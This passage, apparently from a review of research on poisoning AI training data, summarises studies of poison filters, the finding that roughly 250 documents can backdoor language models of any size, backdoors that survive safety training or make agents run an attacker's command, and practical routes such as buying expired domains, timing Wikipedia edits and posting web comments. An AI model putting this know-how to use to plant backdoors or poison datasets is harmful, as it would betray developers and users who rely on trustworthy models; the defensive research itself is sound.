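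The test may have made the filters' task harder than necessary, because the researchers removed duplicates before running each detector. A detector called DATE had a recall of 40% on the instructions but a precision of only 2%, which would fit a dataset with only about five different poisoned instructions left, two of which DATE flagged. If so, the attacker had sent the same few requests over and over, and removing the duplicates erased probably the clearest sign of the attack. A filter that counted repeated requests might have done much better. An attacker who knew about such a filter could presumably vary the requests, but the study didn't test attacks designed to pass a filter.

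### Looking for what an attack needs

An attacker can disguise individual poisoned examples, but together they still have to change what the model learns. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a filter around this idea in *TraceGuard*. They reasoned that a few poisoned examples can outweigh a large dataset only if they share a pattern and all push the model in the same direction, so a filter should look for traces of that shared effect.

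TraceGuard works on images paired with text. Suppose an attacker wants a model to call a certain breed of dog a cat, and contributes pictures of the dogs with captions about cats. The pictures most similar to a poisoned one will mostly have captions about dogs, but the captions most similar to its caption will mostly belong to pictures of cats. Several of TraceGuard's six measurements test for this mismatch. The others test for phrases that recur across the dataset, and for phrases whose removal would make a caption better fit the pictures most similar to its own.

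A rare genuine example can score highly on any one measurement, so TraceGuard ranks the examples in several ways and looks for those near the top of several rankings. It decides how many to remove from the point where agreement between the rankings drops off, so it does not need an estimate of how much of the dataset is poisoned. It can then revise the list of examples to remove, for example by narrowing it to those that share an uncommon phrase and adding others that contain the phrase.

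Li and colleagues tested it on 19 attacks, alongside three other filters. The table gives the averages.

| Filter | What it looks for | Poison removed | Genuine data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | Several signs of a shared pattern | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC | Text that a vision-language model finds inconsistent with the image | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore | Text that matches its image poorly | 36.5% | 4.6% |
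| Detect-CLIP | Unusual density of neighbouring examples | 7.4% | 3.8% |

TraceGuard removed at least 90% of the poisoned examples in every attack, along with 0% to 16.2% of the genuine data. After filtering, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

But one attack still succeeded 94% of the time after TraceGuard had removed 91% of its poison, slightly more often than without the filter. When Li and colleagues removed all the poison in a follow-up test, the success rate fell to 1.6%, which shows that the attack had succeeded because of the few examples TraceGuard missed.

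Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard works. They adapted three of the attacks by varying the text, altering the images, or both. For two of the three attacks, the results supported the idea behind the filter. TraceGuard still caught all the poison when only the text was varied. In one of these two attacks, altering the images as well could hide nearly all the poison, but doing so cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%.

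The third attack was a clear exception. With two alternative wordings, TraceGuard caught 13% of the poison instead of 100%, and it removed 10% of the genuine data instead of 5%. The attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Success rates varied a lot between training runs, but the change of wording didn't seem to weaken the attack. An attack may therefore need a shared pattern that TraceGuard doesn't measure.

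TraceGuard's performance also depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, in ways that are hard to predict. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the dataset for one attack with different shares, TraceGuard caught all the poison at 20%, but at the four shares they tried below 5% it caught none and still removed 10% of the data each time. Yet it had caught all the poison in the main test of the same attack, where the removal figures imply a share of only about 0.3%. For another attack, with a share of 25%, it caught all the poison but discarded a third of the genuine data.

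### Learning from a few confirmed examples

A provider could try to avoid these problems with a trusted reference set, but someone has to check that the set is clean. *SAGE* cites a 2023 study by Zeng and colleagues in which the performance of five defences that rely on reference sets collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One of them did worse than chance with a single poisoned image among 100.

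Checking by hand may not prevent this. In the same study, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poison in attacks that subtly changed the images but not their labels. Suppose 1% of a dataset is poison of this kind and a provider picks 100 images at random for its reference set. If the inspectors miss 86% of the poison, the set has a 58% chance of containing at least one poisoned image.

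The filter that *SAGE* proposes, also called SAGE, makes use of the poison that inspectors do find. For CIFAR-10, it needs 22 verified examples, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a different image collection measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. SAGE then gives image i the score

g(i) = Σ wᵢⱼgⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

where gⱼ is 1 if verified example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight wᵢⱼ increases steeply with the similarity between i and j. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5, meaning that the two poisons have at least as much total weight as the 20 clean images. It doesn't fit any parameters to the verified examples, since any model trained on only 22 images would simply memorise them.

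The researchers tested SAGE on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. They used three attacks, each at three strengths, meant to make a model misclassify one particular picture. The table gives the range of average results for SAGE and three other filters.

| Filter | Poisoned images removed (of 500) | Genuine images removed (of 49,500) |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 480–500 | 272–506 |
| Deep k-NN, which compares labels with those of the nearest neighbours | 19–219 | 186–188 |
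| Meta-Sift, which ranks images by how likely they are to be clean | 24–105 | 895–976 |
| EPIC, which drops images with an isolated effect on training (model adapted from an existing one) | 374–481 | about 8,700–8,900 |
| EPIC (model trained from scratch) | 57–60 | about 19,300–20,100 |

SAGE discarded at most about 1% of the genuine images, and the attacks then succeeded in no more than 5% of trials. EPIC kept the attack success rate equally low in some tests, but only by discarding about 40% of the dataset when the model was trained from scratch. Reporting only the attack success rate would make the two filters look equal in those tests.

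SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It removed 126 of the 250 poisoned images and about 61 of the 99,750 genuine ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. It reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

Finding the two confirmed poisons may take a lot of work. If 1% of the data is poisoned and inspectors miss 86% of the poison, they would have to examine about 1,400 random images, on average, to find two. Investigators might find them sooner after an attack if they knew where to look. The method also assumes that the remaining poison resembles the confirmed examples. The researchers point out that an attacker could make the poisoned examples more varied, though this would probably make each one less effective. They didn't test this, or what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples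 is poisoned.

### Whose data the filters remove

A filter that discards an average of 5% of genuine examples may discard more from some sources than from others. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on datasets that contained no poison. It removed between 5% and 10% of each dataset that came from a single source, but 20% of a mixture containing equal numbers of examples from four sources. From that mixture, it discarded 5.7% of the examples from COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and 41.4% of those from CC3M.

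After this filtering, CC3M would make up about 18% of the dataset instead of 25%, even though nobody had poisoned the data. CC3M's captions come from web pages, while paid workers wrote COCO's to a common set of instructions, so the web captions may simply have been more varied. Requiring several measurements to agree didn't prevent the losses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that uneven removal could change what a dataset contains, and warn against treating an example's removal as proof that its contributor meant harm.

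The experiments with SAGE show how a gap in the reference set can cause such losses. When the verified clean images covered all ten classes equally, the filter removed about 200 genuine images. When the researchers picked the clean images at random, so that some classes could have few or none, it removed between 1,500 and 2,200. Covering ten classes is easy, but the provider would find full coverage much harder because its mail includes thousands of rare kinds and it has no list of them.

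These experiments counted how many genuine examples the filters removed from each source or class, but not from each language or dialect, so they can't show how often a filter would remove a Welsh newsletter. The provider could try to measure this by running its filter on mail it knows is genuine. But if a kind of message makes up one in 100,000, the provider would have to check about two million messages to find 20 of that kind, and 20 would give only a rough estimate of the share the filter removes.

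## Experiments: how much poisoned text changes a language model

A filter that misses 50 poisoned documents can still stop an attack that needs 5,000, but not one that needs only 50. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text needed in a language model's pretraining as a share of the training data. That assumption made large models seem safer, because they train on more text and an attacker who needs a fixed share of it has to write more.

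A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes good use of limited computing power.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters and let the attacker write 0.1% of the training text. This was 100 million of 100 billion tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels. The simplest attack, which made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared, still worked when the attacker wrote only 0.001% of the text. But because every model trained on the same amount of text, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data rose and fell together, so the experiment couldn't show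 which mattered.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

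Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model gives to an average token, so gibberish scores high. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

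With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016%. The table gives the same calculation for each size, along with the number of documents of that length that an attacker would need for a share of 0.1%.

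| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The backdoor also developed at a similar stage in models of different sizes, after they had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents. This was clearest in the runs with 500 of them.

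The researchers tried only three counts of poisoned documents, so the smallest sufficient number lies between 100 and 250 at each model size. That number could have doubled between the smallest model and the largest without the researchers detecting it. But the amount of training text grew almost 22-fold, and they would have noticed if the number had grown in proportion. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may have partly offset the dilution of the poisoned text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked about equally well when a model of the same size trained on up to four times as much text.

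A filter that removed 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would have stopped this attack, since 100 were too few. The attacker could respond by sending more. If the filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker would need to send 25,000 to get 250 through, assuming it misses each one independently. But if all the documents follow one pattern that the filter can't detect, 250 would still be enough.

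### Changing the mixture

Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training, so the researchers could resume training partway through. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well whatever their share.

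A model learns from examples in batches and updates its parameters once per batch. Souly and colleagues found that packing a lot of poison into one batch made each poisoned example less effective, and they suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn from the poison. When they used batches that contained nothing but poison, the model needed four of them, or about 4,100 examples, whether it had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training. A real attacker's documents would rarely land in the same batch, so this inefficiency is mostly a result of how the test was set up.

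The researchers also poisoned the fine-tuning of two finished models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Llama backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the backdoor was the switch to German. It needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

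The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results. With β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the success rate was about

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The success rate stays constant as n grows only if 0.86^β × ln n stays the same. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 raises ln n by two thirds, which three or four more poisoned examples offset. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the results about as well, so there is little reason to trust this one outside the range they tested.

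The training settings mattered far more than the amount of clean data. One of these settings is the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. When the researchers lowered it by a factor of 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

Earlier studies of fine-tuning also used small numbers of poisoned examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets that include instructions submitted by users. According to Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make T5, an early language model from Google, treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. But such studies didn't vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately. Newer work suggests that no single number applies to all tasks. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), attacks using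 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, succeeded at least 99% of the time in some scenarios. In others, they succeeded less than 8% of the time even when 2% of the data was poisoned.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

Word scores in a spam filter help to explain these results. If the spammer adds s spam messages containing a word, and a fraction f of the N legitimate messages also contain it, the word's score is roughly

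s/(s + fN)

If "allotment" occurs in one legitimate message in 10,000, a spammer needs 20 messages to bring its score to 50% in a dataset of 200,000. In a dataset of 20 million, the spammer needs 2,000, the same share. But if the spammer invents a string that no legitimate message contains, f is zero and the score doesn't depend on N, so the provider can add any amount of legitimate mail without changing it. With smoothing, the string has to occur several times before its score approaches 100%, but the number of occurrences needed doesn't depend on N either.

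Something similar probably happens when a language model is trained, although the model doesn't keep a separate score for each string. Each update on a poisoned document makes gibberish more likely after the trigger. An update on an ordinary document has little direct effect on this, because the document doesn't contain the trigger. In the averaging detector, by contrast, every message moves the same centre, so genuine mail counteracts the attack and produces the limit v/(1 − v).

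The separation isn't complete, since a language model uses the same parameters for everything it predicts. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the backdoors slowly weakened. Backdoors from poison scattered through a whole dataset may weaken less, because the model keeps training on new poisoned documents.

These results are consistent with Kearns and Li's proof that a learner can tolerate a certain share of malicious examples. Their error rate is an average over genuine inputs, which almost never contain the trigger, so a model can have a very low error rate and still have a working backdoor.

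Microsoft claimed in 2019 that enough malicious data becomes trusted, but didn't say whether "enough" meant a number of examples or a share of the dataset. For a backdoor with a unique trigger, the experiments suggest that the number is what matters. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated the 250-document result as evidence against the intuition that larger datasets dilute poison. That is fair for this kind of backdoor, but dilution should work when genuine data competes with the poison.

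### Where the share still matters

Indiscriminate poisoning is the clearest case. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, depended on the poisoned share ε approximately as

Δ ≈ Cε^a

where C and a varied with the size of the model and how long it had trained. An attacker who wanted even a 1% share of the largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments would have to supply 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length they used.

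Theory suggests that the exponent a should usually be 2. If the poison shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the model started at the point of lowest loss, the loss rises with the square of the shift. Halving the poisoned share would then cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that weren't whole numbers, and they propose that the long tail is involved. Limiting the influence of extreme examples weakens the poison but also loses genuine information, as defences that ignore rare features do. In their explanation, the best compromise between weakening the poison and keeping that information produces a fractional exponent.

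Halder and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simple regression model. A number q describes the tail, and is smaller when extreme values are more common. The exponent is 2 − 2/q when data is very plentiful, but q/(q + 2) when the number of dimensions grows along with the amount of data. For q = 3, these are about 1.33 and 0.6, so reducing the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to about a twentieth in the first case and a quarter in the second. They describe the extension of this theory to language models as a hypothesis.

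Poison can also compete with genuine text when an attacker wants to spread a false belief. In one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, the poison favoured one product over another or stated a false fact, such as that California is larger than Texas. There was no trigger, so the attack could affect anyone who asked about the subject. Poisoned models chose the attacker's preferred answer more often than clean models. Genuine documents about Texas and California should weaken this attack, although they can't weaken a backdoor in the same way. If so, obscure subjects are easier targets, just as rare words are in a spam filter. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the size of the dataset, so their experiment doesn't test this.

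A medical study has the same limitation. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 articles. Harmful output increased by 4.8%, while the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. They calculated that an attack on a model with 20 times as much training data would take 40,000 articles, which assumes that the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. That assumption is reasonable for vaccines, because a larger collection of web text will also contain more genuine articles about them, but it would be a poor one for a made-up drug name that appears nowhere else.

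### What survives later training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations, then train it on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each. This later training could remove a backdoor even if nobody knows it is there.

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks this way, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. After both stages of later training, some models still answered with gibberish up to 100% of the time when the trigger appeared, but behaved like clean models without it. An attack that made models repeat confidential instructions also survived, as did the false beliefs. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. After safety training, models poisoned with it were no less safe than clean ones.

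It isn't clear that safety training prevented harmful answers. The trigger still changed these models' behaviour, but they often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. But they inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which a contributor to a pretraining dataset couldn't do.

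Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their gibberish backdoors survive realistic later training, but they did try to remove the switch to German by training models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a larger set cut it to almost zero in Pythia. This training targeted the unwanted behaviour directly, which a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor might not think to do.

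Enough ordinary clean data could also remove a backdoor. When the researchers put all the poison at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. The attack worked much better when the poison was mixed evenly through the data.

More recently, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor can survive a full course of later training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, run the attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, with a final stage that rewarded the agents for completing tasks correctly.

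In the largest model, the later stages of fine-tuning did almost nothing to weaken the attack. The researchers tried each test prompt 32 times after the final stage, and the agent issued the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 92.0% after the first stage. In single attempts, the attack succeeded about half the time. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they were as capable as clean agents.

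The 92.7% figure is for a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. The researchers tested the two triggers on different kinds of request, so the difference in triggers may not explain the whole gap. But anomaly detectors could miss this kind of poisoning, because neither the trigger nor the rest of the poisoned text had to look unusual.

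### Behaviours that take more poison

For this attack, 250 poisoned documents were not enough, and Hu and colleagues measured a success rate of zero at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4%. Their documents were only about 200 tokens each, but 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to produce gibberish. The agents' behaviour was harder to learn and had to survive the later training. At a share of 0.1%, the largest model's training data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents.

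These tests can't show whether the harder behaviour also needs a constant number of documents. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the main experiment on the largest model with this trigger, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so chance could explain much of the difference between the models.

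In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the success of a fine-tuning attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. They fine-tuned an agent 161 times to perform a hidden harmful action when a trigger appeared, varying the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately. The attack never became reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often did. The poisoned share of the data didn't predict success. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs on the same amounts of data had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

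The share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there was at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored agents misbehaved on at most 2% of requests that lacked the trigger. When there was more poison than clean data, only 7 of 27 did. The attacker in this study controlled the whole training process, which a contributor doesn't. But a contributor's small share would, if anything, help to keep a backdoor hidden, as long as there were enough poisoned examples. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) study attacks on coding agents through fine-tuning, and describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can cause malicious code to be executed.

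Nobody has published a comparable pretraining experiment on a model close to the size of today's strongest. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues note that the leading models are orders of magnitude larger than theirs. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, because the success rate in their main experiment rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Success in *ToxScreen* (2026) didn't rise steadily with model size. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion. A backdoor that caused classification errors worked well at every size except 8 billion, where it succeeded 2% to 15% of the time.

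All the pretraining experiments also put the poison directly into the training data. An outsider's documents would first have to get through the collector's processing, which often removes duplicates and low-quality pages. Graf and colleagues tested this step in 2026 with text injected through comments. Zhang and colleagues think a filter for improbable text might catch documents full of gibberish, but that poison written in normal English, such as the false claims about products they used, would probably pass most filters.

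## Measurements: whether outsiders' contributions reach web-scraped datasets

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in a language model's training data may have to publish far more, because most web pages never get into a training set. Researchers have estimated how many get in by following web content through the steps from live page to finished dataset.

### From a web page to a training set

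Suppose the gardening society also posts its newsletters on a website that accepts comments, and a spammer leaves a comment there. The comment can reach a language model only if a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, visits the page afterwards. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly publishes new snapshots of the web, instead of crawling the web themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that the model's web data began as 252.6 billion documents from 104 of these snapshots.

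A saved page is mostly code, so the developer runs a program that extracts the main text and discards the rest, such as menus. This program may discard the comments too. Simple rules then remove pages that are very short, very repetitive or full of symbols. If the dataset is meant to be in English, a language filter removes pages in other languages, which would include the Welsh newsletter and the spammer's comment with it. A quality classifier scores the remaining pages and removes those with low scores, and another program removes duplicates. The developer saves the result as a fixed dataset, so if the comment has passed every filter, it stays in the dataset even if the society deletes it from the page a week later.

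*FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of pipelines as largely the same. Pipelines filter each page mainly by its form, without checking who wrote it or whether it is true.

Limiting training data to well-known websites would exclude most of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ranked the domains in Common Crawl into tiers by how well other sites linked to them. In August 2026, the two lowest tiers, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, held 99% of the domains and 70.5% of the pages with enough text to analyse.

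### Buying websites that a dataset already lists

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who uses the dataset downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after somebody compiled the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the domains may have new owners by then. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address.

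The attacker replaces content that the dataset already lists, so strictly speaking this isn't poisoning by contribution. But the practical difference is small. An expired domain would otherwise supply no picture, so the attacker in effect adds one to an existing caption. The attacker can't change the caption or add new addresses to the list.

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. The table shows seven of these datasets.

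| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
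| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired. But compiling the list of pictures for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so 0.1% of them were already on expired domains the day it came out. Those domains cost less than $1,000 in total.

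The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the purchase. To find out how many still do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received. They answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, so downloaders got no more than they would have from an expired domain. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, and those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. People were still downloading CC3M at least 29 times a month, years after its release.

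The researchers tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten pictures and a wrong label for each, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 entries on cheap expired domains whose captions already contained that word, and replaced the images with the chosen picture. Each set of 1,000 made up 0.00025% of the dataset. A model trained on this copy gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label chosen for them. In a similar test, the researchers got a safety filter to classify nine of ten harmless pictures as indecent.

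Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack, and found none. In CC3M, one domain had both a new owner and changed pictures, but the owner was a domain reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 180 million pictures had changed since the dataset's release, so they could inspect only a sample of the domains. They could have missed an attack on a few obscure domains.

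After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began publishing checksums, which let users detect changed pictures. Three large datasets that came out in 2023, after the first version of the paper, did not include checksums.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots, not the live site. If a snapshot captures a malicious edit before somebody reverts it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

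When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshot program, it copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so they could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach most articles. They then used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history to estimate how long malicious edits last, without making any edits themselves. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

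From these figures, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English articles would end up in a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed because their snapshots were more predictable.

The estimates use cautious assumptions about timing, and an attacker could try the same article more than once. The 6.5% figure is more informative about an attacker who targets a few obscure articles than about one who targets all of Wikipedia. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would take an edit to every article, and the researchers expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans to stop an attacker long before then.

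The researchers told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, about the weakness before publishing. Wikimedia (2026) has since introduced a new system for exporting its content and stopped making mid-month snapshots. It described the new files as more stable and didn't mention poisoning. The older system still produces one of the article text files. The estimates apply to that system as it worked in 2022.

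### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that can reach many more websites, in which an attacker posts comments on other people's pages and hopes that some of those pages end up in a training set. This is poisoning by contribution in the strict sense, unlike buying an expired domain.

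Graf and colleagues worked with saved copies of web pages and posted nothing on real websites. They took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through Dolma 3's extraction and filtering tools. The table shows what would happen if an attacker tried to comment on a million crawled pages.

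| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The attacker's comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. Removing duplicate pages made no difference. The overall chance of inclusion is

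0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, the attacker would need to try about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

pages. Most of these attempts would fail at once because the page has no comments, so the attacker would post on only about 6,500 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools.

They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, but this comparison assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl. The snapshots behind Olmo 3 average about 2.4 billion documents each.

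The figure of 190,000 depends on two generous assumptions, one of which is that an attacker can post on any page with comments. In a separate sample of such pages, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000.

The other assumption is that 250 short comments would work as well as the 250 much longer documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. A 37.5-word comment is only about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the experiment. Planting the same backdoor may therefore take more than 250 comments.

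### Poisoned and ordinary comments fare about the same

When Graf and colleagues left the ordinary comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments. They concluded that the poison did not significantly affect whether pages passed.

The filters are therefore almost useless as a test for poison. They remove 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, but also 92.8% of the pages with ordinary ones. The share of poisoned pages they miss (5.5%) and the share of ordinary pages they remove (92.8%) add up to 98.3%, barely better than the 100% expected from removing pages at random. Their developers designed them for a different purpose, finding well-written English pages, and a couple of sentences at the bottom of a long page do little to change its overall score.

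For the same reason, the attacker may not be able to improve the odds much. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier ones had survived. The survival rate didn't increase significantly, probably because survival depends more on the page around a comment than on the comment itself.

### Adverts don't get in, and rewriting removes some poison

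Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. Nearly all the slots were empty, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

A crawler that runs the code is no more useful to the attacker. The researchers loaded 10,000 pages this way, and about three quarters of the slots displayed the advert in a separate frame whose contents the crawler couldn't read. About 6% contained readable text, but the samples the researchers inspected had only automatic link suggestions and stray code, not text written by advertisers.

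After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this step on pages that had passed all the filters, using four kinds of poison. A false preference, such as a claim that one company was better than another, survived in 65.3% of pages. Gibberish after a trigger survived in only 1.2%, and instructions repeated word for word survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers to a question survived in 70.0% of pages, but the trigger meant to set them off survived in only 6.7%.

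The attack that worked with 250 documents used gibberish, so rewriting would probably stop most of it. At a survival rate of 1.2%, an attacker would need about 16 million attempts instead of 190,000. Rewriting is much less effective against poison written in ordinary prose, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

### Training models on the comments

To find out whether such comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained language models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3's web data, using about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, as 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. They tested three pairs of companies,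 with 20 new questions for each pair.

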